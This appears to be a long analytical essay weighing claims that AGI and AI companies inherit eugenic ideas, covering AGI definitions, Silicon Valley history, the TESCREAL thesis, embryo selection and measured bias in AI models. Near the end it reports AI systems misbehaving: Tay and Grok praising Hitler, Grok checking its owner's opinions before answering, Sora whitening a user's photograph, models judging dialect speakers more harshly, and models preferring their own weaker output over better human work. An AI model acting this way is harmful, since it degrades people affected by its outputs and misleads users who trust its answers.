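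Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna write in *'Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst'* that after they complained, Bubeck and his colleagues quickly removed the citation and the definition. The revised paper still describes intelligence in terms of reasoning, planning and learning from experience. Bender and Hanna infer that Bubeck's team had no other source to cite and that discussions of intelligence are "race science all the way down".

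The team had other sources, and even the first version discussed two of them, definitions by Legg and Hutter and by the AI researcher François Chollet. Legg and Hutter had also published *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007), which includes entries from ordinary dictionaries. They quoted Gottfredson's sentence 16 years before Bubeck did, and *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) still quotes it alongside four others.

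Bubeck's team had been careless, but their revision helps show how much the definition mattered. When they deleted it, neither their results nor the claim in the paper's title changed. Their experiments, which included asking GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in computer code and to prove in rhyme that there are infinitely many prime numbers, did not depend on heredity, race or g.

### A stronger case from 2025

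Bender and Hanna have since found a better example in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which defines AGI as AI that matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built by analysing a century of test scores. In the theory, g is at the top, broad abilities such as memory and reasoning are below it, and narrow skills are at the bottom. The researchers chose ten broad abilities, gave each a weight of 10%, and added up the results. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing long-term memories.

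On their podcast, Hanna and Bender (2025) discussed the history of the researchers the theory is named after. Raymond Cattell, who had worked with Spearman in London, promoted eugenics for decades, and John Carroll signed the 1994 statement. "Scratch an AGI definition, find a eugenicist," Bender said. This definition of AGI does descend from Spearman's work, and Hendrycks and his colleagues cite the theory openly.

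Hanna added that the project would be eugenicist even if its founders had been blameless, because it reduces ten abilities to one number and ranks minds by it. This goes too far, since piano examiners also add up marks for different skills. Anyone can add up ten scores even if they are uncorrelated, whereas g exists only if they correlate. The total also compares a machine with an educated adult, and it doesn't imply anything about why adults differ or which of them should have children. Bender objected that the phrase "well-educated" implies that education moves people up the scale. The phrase does imply this, but Terman and Pearson insisted that education could not.

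Her other objection is much better. Psychologists checked these tests on people, so we can't assume they measure the same thing in a machine. For example, psychologists can learn something about a child's mind from whether the child remembers a string of digits, but any pocket calculator can do that. This problem would remain even if none of the psychologists had supported eugenics.

### AGI without g

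The word "general" in AGI did not come from Spearman. Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper about military technology to describe systems that could replace human intelligence in almost any industrial or military operation. Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, suggested the phrase again a few years later to distinguish a machine with many abilities from one that could only play chess.

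Some of the most influential definitions concern work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*. Someone applying this definition has to compare machines with people job by job, but doesn't have to believe that one mental capacity explains who is good at which job. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" does involve ranking people. A "Competent" system must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). But these rankings are for particular tasks, so someone near the top for translation could be near the bottom for accountancy.

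Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that every definition of AGI involves a choice about what is worth doing, and OpenAI's leaves out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children. They also warn that critics of AGI risk treating a varied set of ideas as if they were all the same.

Veatch's suspicion about a single scale fits Legg and Hutter better than it fits OpenAI. After reading the definitions of Binet and many other psychologists, they settled on intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and wrote it as a formula:

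intelligence = sum over all computable environments of 2^(−complexity of the environment) × the reward the agent can expect in it

Complexity here means the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and simpler environments count for more. The formula ranks every possible agent on one scale, from a fly to a superintelligence. It doesn't use correlations between people's test scores, and Legg and Hutter expressly reject an IQ-type measure for machines because it would only compare them with a group. So a theorist can arrive at a single scale of intelligence without drawing on eugenics.

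Krakauer found g in AI models by treating them as if they were people taking tests. Across 19 models and five benchmarks, one component accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in humans. He offers mundane explanations, including that the companies train on similar data and that later models are better at everything. In four models released after systems trained to reason at length had arrived, the figure was 64% on a slightly different set of benchmarks, though four models are too few to prove much. He also says that AI researchers had debated general intelligence "largely without reference" to research on human testing, which, if true, means most of them cannot have taken much from Spearman.

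### Stanford and the valley

Stanford's first president, the fish biologist David Starr Jordan, was a prominent eugenicist. Cockerell traces Jordan's inspiration to Louis Agassiz, a Swiss naturalist who believed that human races were separate species. Jordan ran the university until 1913, and Terman arrived in 1910. Both men later joined the Human Betterment Foundation, a Californian group that campaigned for sterilisation.

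Terman's son Frederick is the closest link between these men and the technology business. As a Stanford professor in the 1930s, he encouraged his former students William Hewlett and David Packard to start their electronics company. After the Second World War, as dean of engineering, he won military research contracts and urged Shockley to set up business nearby. The writer Malcolm Harris makes the fullest case for continuity in *Palo Alto* (2023), connecting the father's search for gifted children with the valley's search for gifted engineers. The two searches are similar, but a company can want good engineers without believing any theory of heredity.

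Historians of the valley usually stress other causes. Margaret O'Mara's book *The Code* (2019) gives much of the credit to Cold War defence spending, along with Stanford, venture capitalists and lawyers. She told Cockerell that eugenics was in many ways "an American story", which makes Stanford less unusual; Harvard was full of eugenicists too. Becca Lewis, who appears in the film, wrote a 2025 essay for *The Guardian* on the valley's right-wing politics, but it concentrates on the 1990s and on writers such as George Gilder, who celebrated entrepreneurs and traditional masculinity. Her essay supports Adam Becker's remark that the valley's billionaires were never really on the left, but it is not evidence that they inherited eugenics.

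Shockley opened his semiconductor laboratory in Mountain View in 1956 and won a Nobel Prize in his first year in business. Terman's researchers had tested him as a boy and judged him not bright enough for their study of gifted children. Eight of his best employees left in 1957 because he managed them badly. They founded Fairchild Semiconductor, and two of them later founded Intel. Shockley began his public campaign about race and heredity in the 1960s, after his company had failed and Stanford had made him a professor. Adams reports that the film shows him on television explaining what he called a "voluntary sterilization bonus plan". He proposed to pay people $1,000 for each IQ point they scored below 100 if they agreed to sterilisation. Shockley therefore matters to the valley's history chiefly because of the talented people he hired and then lost, years before he became notorious for eugenics.

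The dates weaken Engadget's suggestion that Shockley's thinking could have influenced John McCarthy. McCarthy and three colleagues used the term "artificial intelligence" in August 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. Shockley was not at Stanford when McCarthy taught there from 1953 to 1955. They could have met in 1952, when McCarthy spent a summer at Bell Labs, where Shockley worked. McCarthy returned to Stanford in 1962, Shockley became a professor there in 1963, and they shared a campus for years, but by then the field already had its name. Engadget offers no letter, paper or recollection showing that Shockley's ideas affected McCarthy's work at any time.

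The Dartmouth proposal lists programming languages, neural networks, creativity and machines that improve themselves, and it does not seem to be based on a theory of human ranking. McCarthy and his colleagues conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence if someone described the feature precisely enough. Veatch's checklist argument has some force here, because they assumed that engineers could break intelligence down into describable parts, though they did not propose to combine those parts into a score.

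### Only a marketing term?

According to Adams, Veatch concludes that "artificial intelligence" is now only a marketing tagline. In the film, McCarthy says that he and his colleagues wanted a simple way to describe their work to possible funders. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the term was marketing from the beginning, used to group unrelated projects and distinguish them from the mathematician Norbert Wiener's cybernetics.

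McCarthy gave a fuller explanation in a televised debate in 1973. He and Claude Shannon, another signatory of the Dartmouth proposal, had earlier collected papers for a book. Shannon found "artificial intelligence" too flashy, so they called the book *Automata Studies*, and to McCarthy's disappointment most of the papers they received were about automata. When he needed money for the workshop, he used "artificial intelligence" both to attract funders and to name his real goal, human-level intelligence.

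Bender herself says that AI is the name of a research field, with regular conferences since 1969. She is right that companies stretch the term to cover everything from chess programs to face recognition, so it is useless for describing any particular product. She also says that the systems called AI are all built for separate purposes. That is true of a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, but a single chatbot now translates, writes software and solves mathematical problems.

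The film's two criticisms of the term are also in tension. Ms. Magazine's reviewer says that AI began as an empty marketing term and that it relies on the eugenicists' idea of general intelligence. If McCarthy's phrase was empty in 1955, it did not bring a theory of intelligence into the field. The eugenic content would have to come from later work, and the best evidence for that is a deleted citation and a psychological theory that was one of many sources for AGI.

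Veatch is just as dismissive of superintelligence. She told Filmmaker Magazine, in a remark that Film Threat quotes, that the concept "disintegrates into a history of pseudoscience and fantasy" once people unpack it. She has good reason to distrust confident predictions from people who are raising money, but the concept does not require a single scale of intelligence. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described a machine that could far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man". If a machine beats every person at every intellectual task, we can say it is ahead without deciding how much chess counts against poetry. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* similarly argues that general intelligence is success at a broad range of goals and that no single number can capture it.

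The history of the idea of intelligence also doesn't determine what machines can do. Even if g is an illusion and every psychologist who believed in it was a bigot, a program that finds a faster way to multiply has still found it, and anyone can check by counting the steps. In October 2026 OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that multiply whole numbers in very slightly fewer than n log n steps, where n is the number of digits, which most experts had thought impossible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described the result in *The Mathocalypse*. The next month the research group Epoch AI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work and found that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any of them. The models stopped at their first attempts and chose their own output over better work by people. These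 results are hard to reconcile if intelligence is a single scale, which is a reason to doubt that it is one, but not to doubt the multiplication result.

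## Whether the history explains today's AI companies and their biased models

Even if the idea of AGI owes little to eugenicists, the people trying to build it might share a eugenicist's outlook. "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 paper by Gebru and Torres in *First Monday*, argues that they do.

### From Huxley to AGI

According to Jaiswal (2025), *The TESCREAL Bundle* by Gebru and Torres divides eugenics into two waves. The first lasted from Galton's time until the 1970s and could change a population only over generations. The second began in the 1990s, when advances in genetics made it seem possible to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres see the TESCREAL beliefs as examples of the second wave.

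Transhumanists want to use technology to give people longer lives, sharper minds and perhaps new senses. The Extropians were the first organised transhumanists, in the late 1980s. Singularitarians expect technology, probably self-improving AI, to advance beyond human understanding. Modern cosmists hope people will upload their minds to computers and spread through space. Rationalists, a community that formed around the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, try to teach people to reason better. Effective altruism overlaps with rationalism and gave rise to longtermism, the view that our effect on the distant future is one of the most important considerations in ethics.

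Transhumanism is linked to the older eugenics through the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in a 1957 essay and became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism itself a form of eugenics. Although Huxley was a eugenicist, he also co-wrote *We Europeans* (1935), an attack on Nazi race theory, so someone could accept his transhumanism without accepting race science.

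Gebru and Torres also argue that the old prejudices survive, and Torres's best evidence concerns Bostrom. In the 1990s Bostrom told the Extropians' mailing list that Black people were less intelligent than white people. When the email came to light in 2023, he apologised for a racial slur in it but, as Torres points out, did not withdraw the claim. Torres also quotes Bostrom listing, among the threats to humanity's future, the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children, which Galton also feared. But Torres leaves out that Bostrom went on to say that IQ scores had been rising for a century and that evolution was too slow for the problem to matter.

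Truthdig also mentions a former effective altruist's report that the movement's leaders tested a scheme for scoring members that deducted points for an IQ below 120. Such a scheme ranks people by IQ, but it has nothing to do with who should have children.

The argument's last step is that these beliefs drive the pursuit of AGI. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profits but considers the beliefs just as important. There is good evidence that the beliefs helped start the race. Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded two institutes that study threats to human survival, was an early investor in DeepMind. Musk and Altman started OpenAI partly because they feared what a badly designed superintelligence might do. But a person can have hopes and fears about superintelligent machines with no opinion about heredity.

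Gebru and Torres describe a route from ideology to biased products. A company that wants one machine to do everything cannot say what the machine is for, so nobody can design tests of where it is safe to use. The machine also needs more training data than the company's engineers are likely to document or understand. This is a serious criticism, but it applies to anyone who builds a general-purpose model, and companies have an obvious commercial reason to build one, since they can sell the same model to a bank and a school.

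Ideology may matter more for persuading other people. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) analyses an essay in which Altman traces a path from melted sand to computer chips to an "Intelligence Age". The paper argues that this story makes the choices of particular companies and investors look inevitable. Executives could use such a story whether or not they believed it.

### One ideology or seven

Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, agrees that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions that outsiders find strange, for instance that human minds are not special and that our descendants should spread across the stars. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven beliefs as if they held them all. Many effective altruists worry about AI without being transhumanists. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delaying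 it will cause deaths.

Torres replies that the two men want much the same future and disagree about the danger of getting there. That seems right, but a label that covers both of them can't explain on its own why a company decides to build AGI. Torres has also said that an effective altruist who works only on poverty or animal welfare isn't a TESCREAList, but in the Truthdig article Torres applies the term to anyone "linked to" more than one of the beliefs, which is a very loose test. *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023) describes the groups more carefully, as "distinct but overlapping communities".

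James Hughes, a transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh, interviewed in Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), treat the TESCREAL thesis as a conspiracy theory in an essay they wrote together. They say that each philosophy in the TESCREAL group has a progressive wing that its critics ignore. The "conspiracy theory" label is unfair, because the people concerned have openly funded and joined one another's organisations.

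Gebru and Torres concede that many people working towards AGI hold none of these beliefs. They say the beliefs drive the race anyway, which could be true if the believers supply the money and set the goals. Knowing why companies outside this circle build the same thing would help assess this claim. Alibaba and DeepSeek in China make general-purpose models much like the American ones. Nobody has traced these companies' plans to the Extropians, but they could be following the Americans.

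*Whose Safety?* (2026) builds on the thesis, arguing that the humanity AI safety researchers hope to save does not include Black and marginalised people. The paper relies on Gebru and Torres for its history, but its criticism of the field's priorities could be fair even if they are wrong about eugenics.

### Choice and coercion

Defenders of genetic enhancement usually answer that, unlike the old eugenicists, they do not force anyone. Alonso and Rueda Etxebarria (2024) call this emphasis on reproductive freedom the fundamental distinction between the two movements. In *Can ‘eugenics’ be defended?*, Veit, Anomaly and colleagues (2021) are willing to keep the word "eugenics", arguing that anyone who approves of prenatal testing already accepts some eugenics and that calling a practice eugenic does not show that it is wrong.

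But eugenics was never entirely coercive. Veit and colleagues acknowledge that some eugenicists always rejected any role for the state, and Fisher's family allowances would not have forced anyone to do anything. Even *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, which favours letting parents influence their children's genes, calls blaming everything on coercion a "shallow analysis". Parents can also feel pressure without a law. In *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?*, Fechtel (2026) accuses embryo-screening companies of pushing parents to help their children compete from the first moments of life.

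A more useful question is whom the choice is meant to benefit. Parents who screen embryos for Tay-Sachs, a fatal inherited disease, want to spare a child and have no plan for the population. Jonathan Anomaly, one of Veit's co-authors, was worried about the population when he wrote in 2018 that successful women who chose cats over children would have "bad effects on the gene pool". That worry is eugenic even if every parent chooses freely. Anomaly now speaks for the embryo-selection company Herasight, according to Mother Jones (2026).

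### Musk, Thiel and Altman

Musk talks about births more than the other two. He has called population collapse a much bigger risk to civilisation than global warming, though Fortune (2024) points out that the United Nations does not think falling fertility necessarily means collapse. He has at least 14 children by at least four women and wants a "legion" of them, according to Axios' *Musk's baby machine* (2025). Shivon Zilis, the mother of four of them, told his biographer that he "really wants smart people to have kids", which is close to what Galton wanted. Yet Musk has said he stayed out of genetic enhancement because of "the Hitler problem".

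Thiel, too, has argued that falling birth rates threaten industrialised countries, as Genetic Literacy Project's *Silicon Valley ‘superbabies’* (2025) reports, and he was an early benefactor of the founder of Orchid, an embryo-screening company. His investment firm led a $3.5 million funding round for Nucleus, which lets parents compare embryos by estimated IQ. Nucleus projects a difference of 14.3 points among ten embryos, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. Mother Jones cites a 2019 calculation that parents who screened five embryos could expect to gain only 2.5 points on average. Nucleus's figure is the spread between embryos, while the 2019 figure is the average benefit, which is what parents would be paying for.

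Altman wrote in 2017 that "genetic enhancement is going to happen". *Genetically Engineered Babies Are Banned* (Glazer, Long and Marcus, 2025) reports that he and his husband, Oliver Mulherin, backed Preventive, a company that wants to edit embryos to prevent hereditary disease. Fortune (2025) names only Mulherin as an investor. Preventive has raised $30 million and denies that it is trying to make babies more intelligent. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Silicon Valley’s tech elite want to make superbabies. They shouldn’t* also lists Altman among the backers of embryo-screening companies.

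These men do take an interest in other people's genes, and Musk's extends to who has children. But none of these reports ties that interest to how their AI works, for instance to a dataset that Altman chose or a test that he dropped. Mother Jones does find a connection in the opposite direction, from fear of AI to genetic enhancement. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician, spent seven years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Thiel helped to fund, trying to work out how to keep AI from destroying humanity. He decided that he was not clever enough, and now promotes research into editing embryos in the hope that smarter people will solve the problem.

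### What Veatch saw in Sora

Veatch's complaint about Sora concerns what models produce, whatever their owners believe. By her account, a friend signed her up in 2024 for a group of artists whom OpenAI had invited to try an early version. One member, a woman of colour, gave the model photographs of herself and asked it to show her in an art gallery. It kept her braids and clothes but made her white. Veatch told Pulliam-Moore that the program had treated a gallery as a "white space". She told anlen and Cizek that when she asked for women standing in a coffee shop, they wore less in each new version.

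Veatch's descriptions of OpenAI's answer vary. She told Pulliam-Moore she had heard back that her complaint was "very cringe" and that nothing could be done. She told anlen and Cizek that the company's artist liaison gave her a document to put her research in, and that she was later referred to an outside diversity specialist. These accounts could both be true, but neither interview includes OpenAI's side. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it was closing Sora, so outsiders can no longer rerun her prompts.

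Reece Rogers and Victoria Turk tested a later version of Sora for WIRED in 2025, running 25 prompts ten times each and reviewing the 250 videos. Every pilot was a man and every flight attendant was a woman. When they asked for a fat person running, most of the videos showed someone who was not fat. OpenAI told them that bias was an industry-wide problem and that it was researching changes to its training data and to users' prompts. The results make Veatch's general complaint easy to believe, though the test did not cover the whitening of a real person's photograph.

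### How a model becomes biased

Image and video models learn from captioned pictures, mostly from the web. Veatch says she sent OpenAI work by Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who studies such collections. In 2020 Birhane and Vinay Prabhu found racist slurs among the labels of 80 Million Tiny Images, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology then withdrew. A year later, with Emmanuel Kahembwe, they found that searching LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images, for ordinary words connected with women, such as "Latina", returned pornography. A model trained on pictures like these could easily generate undressed women in a coffee shop scene. But OpenAI has not released Sora's training data, so outsiders cannot check whether this explains Sora's output.

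Training on more data can make a model more biased. In 2024 Birhane and her colleagues tested 14 models that match pictures with words, giving them portraits and a list of labels that included "criminal". When the training set grew from 400 million to 2 billion images, the larger models became 65% more likely to apply that label to a Black man and 69% more likely to apply it to a Latino man.

Models also exaggerate what they learn. In 2023, Bloomberg asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for 300 pictures of people in each of 14 jobs. About 3% of the judges it produced were women, compared with about a third of judges in the United States. Biased pictures on the web partly explain the gap. Engineers also usually run these generators with a setting called guidance, which makes an image match its prompt more closely but reduces variety, so uncommon results such as female judges become even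 rarer.

Even an attempt to make a model safer can introduce bias. OpenAI filtered sexual and violent images out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2, and found that the word "woman" appeared 14% less often in the captions and the word "man" 6% less often. The filter had removed more pictures of women, probably because more of the sexual images showed them. OpenAI then gave the remaining images different weights to correct the imbalance.

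Language models are biased in less visible ways. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave five families of models sentences in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning anyone's race. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, the models convicted 68.7% of the speakers of African American English and 62.1% of the others. In imaginary murder cases, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the speakers of African American English and 22.8% of the others. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the newest models described them favorably. Training with human feedback had improved the models' statements about race without reducing their bias against the dialect.

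Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found a different bias in 2025. They asked several leading models to decide which job applicants to interview, changing only the details that suggested race and sex. When the prompts included realistic information about the employer, the models favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men, by up to 12%. This result makes more sense if models' biases depend on the data and on later training, which can overcorrect for bias in one situation and leave it uncorrected in another. It would be very strange if models had simply inherited the eugenicists' ranking of races.

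### Why companies do not fix it

The film opens with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft took it down after about 16 hours, by which time it was praising Hitler. Users had discovered that Tay would repeat what they told it to say, and it also learned from their conversations. Microsoft apologised and said it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. Tay is a good example of carelessness, but trolls supplied the racism, and Microsoft removed the chatbot quickly because it was embarrassing.

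Veatch uses eugenics to explain why companies neglect bias. Her explanation would be stronger if internal messages showed executives dismissing a complaint because of what they thought of the people harmed, or if companies whose leaders fund embryo selection did less about bias than others with similar money and deadlines. Nobody seems to have published evidence of either. Deadlines could also explain the inaction, as could embarrassment and technical difficulty, which the replies Veatch reports from OpenAI suggest.

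Companies have also done more about bias than her account suggests. In 2022 OpenAI changed DALL-E 2 to produce a wider range of people when prompts did not specify race or sex. In 2024 it compared ChatGPT's answers to users with different names and found harmful stereotypes in about 0.1% of cases. That is reassuring about names, but the test would not detect the dialect bias that Hofmann and his colleagues found. Google's Gemini model overcorrected in February 2024, drawing Black and Asian people in Nazi uniforms. Google stopped Gemini from making pictures of people and explained that it had tuned the model to show a range of people without allowing for cases where that made no sense. These fixes were often superficial, but Google's mistake suggests that the company did care about race.

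Companies now have a financial reason to do less about bias in their models. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies not to buy language models that promote diversity, equity and inclusion, which his order called an ideological dogma. A company could weaken its work on bias to keep a government contract without believing anything about heredity.

The best evidence that an owner's beliefs can affect a model comes from Musk's chatbot Grok. In July 2025 his company xAI instructed Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and within days it praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had made Grok echo extremist posts by users. Later that month, people noticed that a new version sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. These incidents involved politics and antisemitism rather than a theory of who should have children. But Musk also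 has opinions about that, so Grok is a sensible place to look for the link Veatch describes.
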